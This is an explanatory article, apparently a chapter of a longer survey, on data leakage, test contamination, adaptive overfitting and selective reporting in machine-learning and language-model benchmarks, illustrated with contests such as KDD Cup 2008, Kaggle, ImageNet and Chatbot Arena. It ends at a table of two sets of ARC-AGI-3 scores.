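In principle, leakage is simple to prevent when the task is to predict the future. A model making a prediction at time t may use only what was known at t, and the outcome must come later. Kaufman and colleagues generalise this into a rule they call learn-predict separation, which requires the people who prepare the data to keep illegitimate information away from the model before it learns or predicts.

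The rule is harder to follow when a database is constantly updated. Rosset's co-authors at IBM once used the text of companies' websites to try to predict which companies would buy IBM products in the year after 2006. They had only the current websites, some of which mentioned WebSphere, an IBM product, because the company had already bought it. They deleted such words by hand, but subtler traces may have remained.

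### Patient numbers in KDD Cup 2008

The 2008 KDD Cup was about finding breast cancer in X-ray images. Siemens, which organised it, supplied data on 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Siemens software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots in the images and described each one with 117 numbers. Only 623 of the spots were cancerous. Each patient also had an identification number, which should have been meaningless.

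Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, report that they plotted the data by patient number before building their models and found that the numbers fell into groups with very different cancer rates:

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
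| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the test data. Perlich and colleagues suspected that Siemens had combined records from different hospitals, such as a screening clinic and a cancer centre. The organisers later explained that they had combined records from different periods to include more cancer cases.

The team added the number group to its models and won both tasks. The first task was to rank the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous. The score was the area under a curve between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image, so the maximum was 0.1. The team scored 0.0933, which means its ranking identified about 93 per cent of the cancer patients on average over that range, and the runner-up scored 0.089. In the team's own tests, adding the number group had raised a simple model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, a gain about as large as the winning margin. But reordering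 the spots had also added 0.003, so it is unclear whether the leak decided this task.

The patient numbers clearly decided the other task, in which entrants had to list as many healthy patients as possible and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. The team's models typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients without the numbers, but reached about 1,100 with them. The team submitted 1,020 patients, far more than the next best entry. This score mostly measured how well the team had worked out where the records came from. A hospital could not use the method, because the number it assigns to a new patient would not reveal whether she is healthy.

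Deleting the patient numbers would not have solved the problem. Perlich and colleagues tried to predict each patient's number group from the 117 image features, using only the harmless spots. Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random member of the group higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.865 for the lowest numbers and 0.75 for the highest, so the images differed between groups, perhaps because of how the machines were calibrated. Any reasonable model could partly predict the group, and therefore the cancer rate, from the images, so every entrant's score was probably too high.

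Rosset and colleagues argue that whether a model may use the patient number depends on why the groups' cancer rates differ. If patients received their numbers because they had cancer, as seems to have happened here, a model must not use them. If the numbers merely reflected regions with different cancer rates, using them would be acceptable, though giving the model the region directly would be better.

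The same team won another medical contest that year, run by the research society INFORMS, to find cases of pneumonia caught in hospital. The organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes from the patients' records. This left some records marked as medical but without any diagnosis, and every such record in the test data was a pneumonia case. According to Rosset and colleagues, this clue alone gave an AUC of about 0.84, compared with 0.83 for the runner-up's entry. The winning entry scored 0.88, and so did a version that the team had not given the clue, probably because its automatically built features had captured the clue anyway. Entrants can therefore benefit from a leak they don't know about.

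### Finding the answers on Flickr

In the social network contest that Kaggle ran from November 2010 to January 2011, the answers were available outside the contest data. Entrants received a network of 1.1 million users and 7.2 million links, with random numbers in place of names. The test consisted of 8,960 further links, half real and half invented, and entrants had to estimate how likely each was to be real.

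Forum posts during the contest revealed that the network came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011) explain how they collected their own copy of part of the Flickr network and matched it with the contest's version.

The team began with the users who had the most incoming links. Of the top 30 in one network, 27 were also in the top 30 of the other. To match them, the team compared how much the followers of each pair of users overlapped, since two users who share many followers on Flickr should also share many in the contest data. This identified ten users.

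A program then extended the matching from these ten. For an unidentified user in the contest data, it looked for the Flickr user whose already identified neighbours were most similar:

similarity = |X ∩ Y| / √(|X| × |Y|)

X and Y are the two sets of identified neighbours. If each user has three identified neighbours and they share two, the similarity is 2/√(3 × 3) = 0.67. At first the program accepted a match only if the two users had at least four neighbours in common, the similarity was at least 0.5, and the next best candidate scored at least 0.2 lower. Each match made further matches possible. On an ordinary laptop, the program matched about 120,000 users in a few hours, and 99.3 per cent of the matches that the team could later check were correct.

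The program had identified both users in 64.7 per cent of the test links, so the team could look up whether those links existed on Flickr. In the final entry, they looked up a more reliable 57 per cent of the test links. For another 18.7 per cent, they had several candidates for at least one user, but all the candidates gave the same answer. They predicted the remaining 24.3 per cent with a conventional model trained partly on the answers they had recovered.

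The entry won against 118 other teams with an AUC of 0.981. The runners-up, who did not use Flickr, reached 0.969. The winning score mainly measured success at re-identifying people. The winners' AUC was 0.881 on the links they had to predict instead, although these were harder than average. The runners-up's score is more useful for judging how well a program can predict links in a new network.

A private leaderboard would not have stopped this, because the team could look up both the public and the private answers. Kaggle calculated the public scores on a random fifth of the test links and the final scores on all of them. Once the team had a clear lead, they told the organisers what they were doing and offered to withdraw, but the organisers let them stay. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, in an earlier version of their paper on leakage, treat this case as leakage from an external source.

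### What organisers can check beforehand

Organisers can check for leaks by trying to predict the answers from things that should be irrelevant, such as patient numbers, row order or the pattern of missing values. In 2008, a chart of cancer rates by patient number would have exposed the problem. If the data comes from several places or periods, organisers can repeat Perlich's experiment and test whether a model can predict the source from the negative cases alone. If it can, they should balance the cancer rates across sources, or test on a source absent from the training data.

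Results that look too good are also suspect. In the pneumonia contest, the AUC of a simple model rose from 0.80 to 0.88 when Rosset and colleagues had it treat each number of diagnoses as a separate category rather than as a quantity. Such a small change should not help that much unless having no diagnoses is especially informative.

External sources are harder to deal with. Organisers can ask someone to try to collect the data again or match it with another public dataset. They can also ban outside data, which Netflix allowed, and require winners to submit their source code, as Netflix did. But Narayanan and colleagues point out that a team could secretly recover the test answers, train an otherwise ordinary model on them, and submit code that looks legitimate. Winning programs often combine many models with a huge number of adjustable parameters, so a small unfair advantage would be hard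 to detect.

Better anonymisation is unlikely to be enough. Narayanan and colleagues did not consider the available methods effective for large social networks. They thought essentially the only method with a mathematical guarantee was differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise to what organisers release. Netflix could have published noisy statistics about its films instead of individual ratings, but this would have limited the kinds of program entrants could build. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest because of privacy problems, after an earlier paper by Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that somebody might be able to identify customers from their ratings.

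### Contamination

A large language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pre-training. If that text includes the questions of a public test, or close variants of them, the test is contaminated. This is the same failure as leakage, since the model gets help that it would not have on new problems, but it happens before anyone enters a contest. Narayanan's team knew exactly where its answers came from, but a model's developer may not know that one of billions of pages contains the answers, and the organisers usually cannot search the training data.

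*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with a new version of an old test. The old test, GSM8k, contains about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, which OpenAI published online in 2021. One asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 similar problems without help from language models and called the new set GSM1k.

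The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so Zhang and colleagues matched the number of calculation steps and the size of the answers. They also showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, barely more than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new problems may have been slightly easier.

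Some models still did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 per cent. (Cruz and Aji cite 13 per cent, from an earlier version of the paper.) Nearly all Phi models from Microsoft and Mistral models from the French company of that name scored lower. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test tended to drop more, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that they had memorised part of the test, though other factors clearly mattered too.

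The models whose scores dropped could still do more than recite. Phi-2 lost 6 per cent but solved more than half of the new problems. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a small drop does not prove that a test is uncontaminated, because the test may have become too easy for contamination to matter.

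The GSM1k results cover only models from 2024 or earlier. For newer models, much of the concern is about programming tests. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from a public software project and uses the project's own tests to check the repair. The reports and the correct repairs are on the web. In February 2026, OpenAI advised against using SWE-bench Verified, the checked version it had released 18 months earlier, to judge the strongest models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) lists three reasons OpenAI gave. One was that high scores might reflect earlier exposure to the answers, and the other two concerned faulty tests.

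The successor, SWE-Bench Pro, has the same weakness. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted beside the model's score on the public part of Pro that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic stated in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 results that its checks had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. These disclosures confirm that contamination still affects leading models, but a flagged problem shows only that a model may have seen the answer, not whether it would have failed without it.

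Ganhotra notes that the best result on the public part of Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Better programming and better recall of the answers would both produce such a rise. Telling them apart requires comparing these results with results on new problems of equal difficulty, as was done with GSM1k.

Researchers sometimes compare familiar and unfamiliar problems within one test instead. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two older programming tests, in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan found performance gaps of 32 to 62.5 per cent between the problems most and least similar to the training data. These gaps probably overstate the effect of contamination, because problems that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier.

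### Remedies and their cost in openness

The most direct remedy is to use **fresh items**, written after the model's training data was collected. LiveBench, for example, regularly draws new questions from recent sources. The organisers can publish old questions as they replace them, so outsiders can check the work. But scores from different months are harder to compare because they come from different questions, and good questions are expensive. Scale AI's annotators wrote 2,108 problems to get the 1,205 in GSM1k. A program can produce many variants of a problem by changing its numbers, but a model that has learned the method for one variant can solve them all.

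A **private set** lasts longer because its questions never appear online. However, outsiders cannot check it for wrong answers or unclear questions, and must trust whoever holds it. The secrecy is also incomplete, because organisers have to send the questions to the developer's computers to test a model that runs only there. Zhang and colleagues thought developers would probably not train on the questions, but kept some additional problems back in case the set leaked.

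Some organisers publish one set of questions and keep a similar set private. Developers can practise on the public set, and a much lower score on the private set is a sign of contamination. The comparison is valid only if the two sets are equally hard, which organisers should check as carefully as Zhang and colleagues did.

A **canary string** is a long random code that organisers put in every file of a published test. The test can stay fully open, and developers can search their training data for the code and remove any page that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on the files. But the method depends on developers doing the search, and it fails when somebody copies a question into a forum post without the code.

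In an **overlap check**, the developer searches the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test and removes the matching text. This catches exact copies but may miss a translation or a version of a problem with different names or objects. Some developers therefore also compare texts by meaning, which catches more variants but can also remove harmless text. The test can stay fully public, but only people with access to the training data can run the check, so outsiders usually have to trust the developer's account of the results.

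Secrecy can also be temporary. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95 per cent on it. Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam whose questions become public only after the entries are frozen and scored. In both cases outsiders can eventually check the questions, but the next test needs new ones. After publication, a system with web access may also be able to look up the answers during the test, which filtering its training data cannot prevent.

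## Repeated entries and selective reporting: when the leaderboard itself gives information away

An entrant who can submit hundreds of times to a public leaderboard can combine information from earlier scores to choose later entries that score higher on the test set but do no better on new data. This is called adaptive overfitting. Keeping part of the test set private, as Netflix and Kaggle did, protects the final ranking but not the public one. Many tests of language models have no closing date, so they have no final ranking to protect in this way.

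### How random guesses can climb a leaderboard

Suppose a hidden set has n yes-or-no questions and someone submits one program, written without knowledge of the answers. Its score differs from its true accuracy only by sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 4,000 questions, the score will be within 2.2 percentage points of its true accuracy at least 95 per cent of the time.

Testing many programs does little harm if the developers chose all of them beforehand. For k such programs, the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most

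2k × e^(−2ε²n)

With a thousand programs and 4,000 questions, all the scores will be within 3.7 points of their true values, again at least 95 per cent of the time. This margin is less than twice the margin for a single program.

The formula no longer applies once an entrant looks at some scores before writing the next entry. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that takes no skill:

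1. Fill in k answer sheets at random.
2. Submit them all and note the scores.
3. Discard every sheet that scored below 50 per cent.
4. Answer each question as the majority of the remaining sheets did, and submit the result.

With 4,000 questions, a random sheet gets 2,000 right on average, and luck typically moves the total by about 32 in either direction. The sheets kept in step 3 average about 2,025 right answers, or 50.6 per cent. This advantage is tiny, but each sheet was lucky on different questions, so a vote among many of them is right more often than any one of them. With 500 random sheets, about 250 are kept, and their majority vote scores about 58 per cent, though it is still right only half the time on new questions. Picking the luckiest of the 500 would give about 52.4 per cent.

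With k submissions and n questions, the apparent gain is on the order of √(k/n), so doubling it takes four times as many submissions. The attack works as long as the website rounds scores to the nearest 1/√n (1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions) or finer. Kaggle rounded to a thousandth of a point, so its main protection was a limit on how often entrants could submit.

Some tests have been used far beyond the range where the theory offers any assurance. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Much less information probably leaked than in the worst case, since no single team is likely to have seen all those scores.

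### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when an entry clearly improves on the best one so far. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. Choose a margin η, and start with no best error.
2. When an entry arrives, calculate its error on the hidden set.
3. If the error is lower than the published best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
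4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Here is an invented example with a margin of 0.01:

| Entry | Error on the hidden set | Must be below | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.262 | – | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.248 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.243 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.236 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Entry 4 did better than entry 3 on these questions, but its developer cannot find that out. The random-guess attack also fails, because the attacker no longer learns which sheets scored slightly above 50 per cent.

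The published figure can fall only about 1/η times before it reaches zero. However many entries somebody submits, there are therefore only a limited number of different sequences of replies that they could receive. Each sequence leads to a definite list of entries, so Blum and Hardt could apply the formula for entries chosen beforehand to all the lists at once. They proved that, with a suitable margin, the gap between the published figure and the true error of the best entry so far is very likely to be at most of the order of

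(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

Going from 100 to 10,000 entries on 4,000 questions multiplies this bound by about 1.1, whereas √(k/n) grows tenfold. The bound is loose, though. Ignoring a constant factor, it is about 0.15 for 100 entries, which would be a huge error on a real leaderboard. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n), even if the entrants choose all their entries beforehand.

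The Ladder also has a version that sets its own margin, since a good one is hard to choose before a contest. To raise the published score, an entry must beat the best one so far by at least one standard error of the per-question differences, the same quantity used in the paired t-test. Under a version of the attack adapted to the Ladder, the published score rose no further than it would from picking the highest-scoring of the random answer sheets.

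They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality through the Ladder. Two entries swapped places in the private top ten, and three changed places in the public top ten. Little overfitting had occurred, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does not harm a ranking that is already reliable.

The Ladder estimates only the best result, so an honest entrant learns nothing about a weaker system. If every team has its own Ladder, a team with several accounts gets several Ladders. Blum and Hardt instead propose one Ladder for each place in the ranking, regardless of who submits. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. The Ladder also cannot detect leaked answers or contamination, because a system that has memorised the test does score well on it.

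Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied a more general problem, in which an analyst asks many questions of the same data and wants an accurate answer to every one. Their reusable holdout, published in *Science* in 2015, compares each result on the analyst's own training data with the result on the hidden data. If the two are close, the analyst gets the training result back and learns almost nothing new about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the hidden result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Like the Ladder, the method limits the information it releases, but it can show an analyst that a particular result was a fluke. Guaranteeing accurate answers to every question is harder than guaranteeing an accurate best score. According to Blum and Hardt, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee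 this for many more than n² questions when each may depend on earlier answers.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

These results describe the worst that a determined entrant could do. Most entrants are trying to build a better system, and evidence from real contests is more reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final scores in about 120 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

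*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows some exceptions, contests with large gaps between public and private scores. In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants, Luboš Motl's team led the public ranking but finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise the public score. Its public results had a sharp peak that did not appear in the private ones. Eighth place was still a strong result, so the overfitting misled people about little beyond the order at the very top.

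A search leaderboard provides similar but weaker evidence. *MS MARCO* (2021) compared runs on 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. On the private queries, the top public run ranked third on average by one measure and fourth by another. A drop of two or three places is hard to interpret with only 45 queries, and the top run in a close contest was probably a little lucky anyway.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested two public benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures and ImageNet of larger photographs, and a program must identify what each one shows. The researchers built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and gave crowd workers the original instructions. For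 CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images and the new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ranking hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
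|---|---|---|---|---|
| pnasnet_large_tf | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| nasnetalarge | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| resnet152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| alexnet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| fv_64k | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the drop. Sampling error was too small, at about one point for 10,000 images. The models might have adapted to the old test images, or the new images might have been harder in some systematic way. To separate these two explanations, the team looked at how the drop varied between models. On ImageNet, the results followed a nearly straight line:

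new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model with an original accuracy of 70 per cent would therefore score about 57.5 per cent on the new images, and one with 80 per cent would score 68.6 per cent. A ten-point gain on the old test thus corresponds to a gain of about eleven points on the new one. If years of tuning on the old images had produced that gain, later models should have lost more accuracy than early ones, but they lost less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They could recover the original scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest of their candidate images. That result is weaker evidence than the straight line, because easier images would raise the scores whatever had caused the drop.

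### Why benchmarks worked anyway

Moritz Hardt, one of the Ladder's inventors, has tried to explain why machine learning advanced while everyone reused the same tests. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025), covers the usual complaints, including that researchers build models that exploit quirks of the data and that test scores misrepresent what models can do. According to Agenda Bookshop's description, he finds that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, rather than the evaluation of any one model.

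The ImageNet results support this view. The better of two models on the old test was nearly always the better one on the new images too, although both scored more than ten points lower on the new images.

Blum and Hardt had already suggested why reuse does less damage than the theory allows. If researchers look at the test score only to check whether a new system is well above the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule, and so they ignore the small fluctuations that an attacker would exploit.

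A ranking is reliable only if all the entrants overfit to about the same degree. It can be wrong when one team uses the test far more than its rivals. Even a reliable ranking does not support claims about absolute performance, such as the claim that a program recognises images better than people do.

### Baidu and the submission limit

Both problems arose in 2015, when Microsoft, Google and the Chinese search company Baidu were competing for the lowest error on ImageNet. AIwire (2015) reports that Microsoft reached an error rate of 4.94 per cent in February and Google reached 4.8 per cent five days later. In May, Baidu announced 4.58 per cent. News reports compared these figures with a human error rate of 5.1 per cent.

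The ImageNet organisers allowed each team two submissions a week. On 2 June, they announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November and 13 May, including more than 40 times in five days in March (ImageNet, 2015). The limit allowed about 48 submissions between November and May.

*Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015) reports that the organisers asked Baidu's team to stay out of the contest for a year and said that comparing its results with other entrants' would be unfair. Baidu apologised in a note in its research paper. It also dismissed the scientist responsible, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*.

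It is unclear how much the extra submissions helped. The test had 100,000 images, so an error rate near 4.7 per cent has a standard error of about 0.07 points. If the team had submitted 200 equally good systems with independent errors, the best would have looked about 0.18 points better than it was, almost as much as Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. Versions of one system tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the gain from luck, but using the scores to tune later versions could have increased the overall gain. The organisers could not tell how much of the lead was real, which was reason enough to exclude the result.

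### Picking the best of many private entries

A developer can also benefit from luck without tuning anything, through the same problem of multiple comparisons. Suppose a company trains 27 variants of a model, each of which would answer 70 per cent of all possible questions correctly, and tests each one on its own random sample of 500 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average two standard errors above the mean, or about 74 per cent. If the company publishes only that score, readers will think the model is about 4 points better than it is.

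The gain is smaller if all the variants answer the same 500 questions, because an easy or hard set raises or lowers all 27 scores together. If the errors in the scores have correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.56, it falls from about 4 points to 2.7.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Similarity is hard to measure. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five variants of one small model and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 arithmetic problems. The correlation between variants was about 0.9 when all the questions were pooled, but only 0.46 when the two tests had equal weight, as they do on the leaderboard being studied. The arithmetic test, though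 smaller, produced about 91 per cent of the random variation in the equally weighted score, and the variants differed much more on it. The correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects, instead of single questions, as the random sample in the general-knowledge test.

Of 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, only three had a statistically significant gap, even before any correction for hidden variants. The top model's lead was one of the three, but it would not have been significant if that model was the best of 27 variants with a correlation of 0.56. Private selection hardly matters for the other 391 pairs, because readers should not have relied on their order anyway.

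### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site, now called Arena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. On its scale, the chance that model A wins a vote against model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A lead of 17 points means winning about 52 per cent of the votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64 per cent.

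A developer could privately test several variants on the site under false names and withdraw the ones it did not want, leaving their scores unpublished. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and found 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

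To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated testing more variants, but the paper reports the result inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

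Arena's operators replied that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In the operators' own simulation, based on real votes, testing 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by about 11 points. That figure is plausible, because a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the highest of 50 independent scores would overstate the model's strength by about 14 points. With only 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, the overstatement would be about 25 points.

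The operators also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. A gap of 17 points is unremarkable when the margins are about 20 points on each side. The gap still moved the model past four competitors, which is a good reason not to take small differences in rank seriously.

In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's operators distinguish luck from real differences between variants. They argue that the effect of luck fades because new votes keep arriving after a model's release, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. This answers the statistical objection well. But the variant that Arena's voters like best may not be the best for other purposes, and new votes from the same kind of voter cannot correct for that.

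Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that Arena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena added the publicly released version to the site and said Meta should have made the customization clearer.

Developers can also train on what they learn from the site. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data. When Arena conversations made up 70 per cent of the mixture instead of none, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the result does not show what would happen on the live leaderboard.

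Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test, for example to three at a time. The operators said any developer could already test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. They promised to mark some scores as provisional. The policy of LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, marks the score of any model tested privately before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that developers who want a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release, and must make that model public within two weeks.

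These rules deal with luck and last-minute substitutions. However, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still lets developers test several private variants without stating a maximum. A developer can withdraw a private model during testing but cannot stop the test of a public one. Readers therefore cannot learn how many variants scored lower than the one on the leaderboard.

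Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard organizers ask developers to state how many candidates they had and to provide a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any scores. A stated number is hard to verify, so testing the chosen model on new data is safer. Cruz and Aji's proposed sealed exam would allow each developer only one entry. Developers could still choose that entry by its results on other tests, but not by a lucky score on the exam itself.

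## Running every system under the same rules, and correcting the test

A comparison is unfair if the entries run under different conditions, even when each developer is allowed only one entry. TREC groups normally submit only their software's output, so the organisers cannot control how much computing each group uses.

Submitting output is easy, since a file of ranked lists takes up only a few kilobytes. However, *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* (Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues, 2023) describes three drawbacks. Other researchers often cannot reproduce a run from its published description, entrants have to see the test topics, and published test data can end up in a language model's training data. If entrants submit software instead, the organisers can run it on data that no entrant has seen.

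### One search engine for every entrant

TREC's 2013 Microblog track, on searching Twitter posts, used an arrangement between the two. Twitter's terms forbade anyone to redistribute tweets, so in 2011 and 2012 NIST had given entrants only the tweets' identification numbers, and each group had downloaded the tweets from Twitter. The download program worked slowly to avoid overloading the site, so the collection could not be much larger than 16 million tweets.

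*Infrastructure Support for Evaluation as a Service* (Lin and Efron, 2014) describes what replaced it. The organisers recorded Twitter's public sample stream for two months, which gave them 243 million tweets after deletions. They kept these on their own server and gave entrants a search interface. A group's program sent a query, the number of results it wanted and a maximum tweet ID, which excluded later tweets. The server returned matching tweets with their scores, text and details such as the author's follower count. The group could reorder these results, or use words from them to write a better query, before submitting its final list.

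Twenty groups, more than in any other TREC track that year, submitted 71 runs. Everyone used the same index and the same basic ranking formula, so differences in score came from what each group added. In an ordinary campaign, small technical choices, such as how a program splits text into words, can hide the effect a researcher wants to study.

The main drawback was less variety, because a group with a new way of indexing tweets could not test it. This also affected the pools, because a relevant tweet that the shared engine ranked low for every query had little chance of reaching an assessor. Lin and Efron acknowledged that nobody had yet studied how reusable such a collection was, and they had no long-term plan for keeping the service running. Unlike a TREC collection from the 1990s, which needs little more than storage, the service needs somebody to pay for a server, restart it when it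 crashes and admit new users.

### Running the entrants' software

TIRA, a platform that has handled software submissions for shared tasks since 2012, gives organisers more control. Entrants pack their program and everything it needs into a Docker image, a file that runs the same way on different computers. The organisers run it without internet access and with read-only access to the data, so the program cannot send the test data to its developers, and they cannot adjust it after seeing the topics. TIREx extends TIRA with standard tools for loading document collections, building indexes and scoring search results.

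To demonstrate TIREx, Fröbe and colleagues ran 50 standard search systems on 32 tasks. The 1,600 runs took less than a week on a cluster with 1,620 processor cores and 24 graphics processors. Organisers of a new task can run all the stored systems on it, which gives them strong baselines and a more varied pool even if few groups enter.

Somebody has to pay for that cluster, and stored software can stop working over time. Fröbe and colleagues cite a check of seven search systems, made four years after a 2015 reproducibility challenge. Only one still gave the same results without repairs, and two others did after manual changes. Many of the failures occurred because supporting software had disappeared. Docker images reduce this problem by including that software.

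Running programs offline also excludes some entries. A system that sends its queries to a commercial language model cannot work without the internet, and many of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers.

### How much the conditions change a score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of language models, measured how several running conditions affected scores. One was the scaffold, the part of the harness that instructs the model, gives it tools and passes back the results. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved the score by up to 11 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

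The company that hosts a model can matter even more. Epoch gave several open models the 198 multiple-choice questions in the GPQA-Diamond test and changed only the host. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports from Epoch's chart that one model, GLM-4.6, scored about 80 per cent with some hosts and below 40 per cent with others.

A gap that large mostly reflects failures of the service. Some hosts returned empty or incomplete answers, or refused requests because they had too many. Epoch retried each failed question up to three times and then counted it as wrong. It does not normally do this when it reports a model's score, so the experiment shows how badly a careless test can go. A fault that was harder to notice was that one host never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed equally well at all three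 levels.

Changing the prompt and the randomness settings made little difference. One model's GPQA-Diamond score ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. The standard error on the test's 198 questions is about 3 points, and Epoch AI found that the differences were not statistically significant. In a separate comparison, it found that most developers' own GPQA scores agreed closely with its results. The harness matters most when a model has to work through many steps with tools.

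### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize organisation published two sets of scores for it on the same day. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes these results:

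| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
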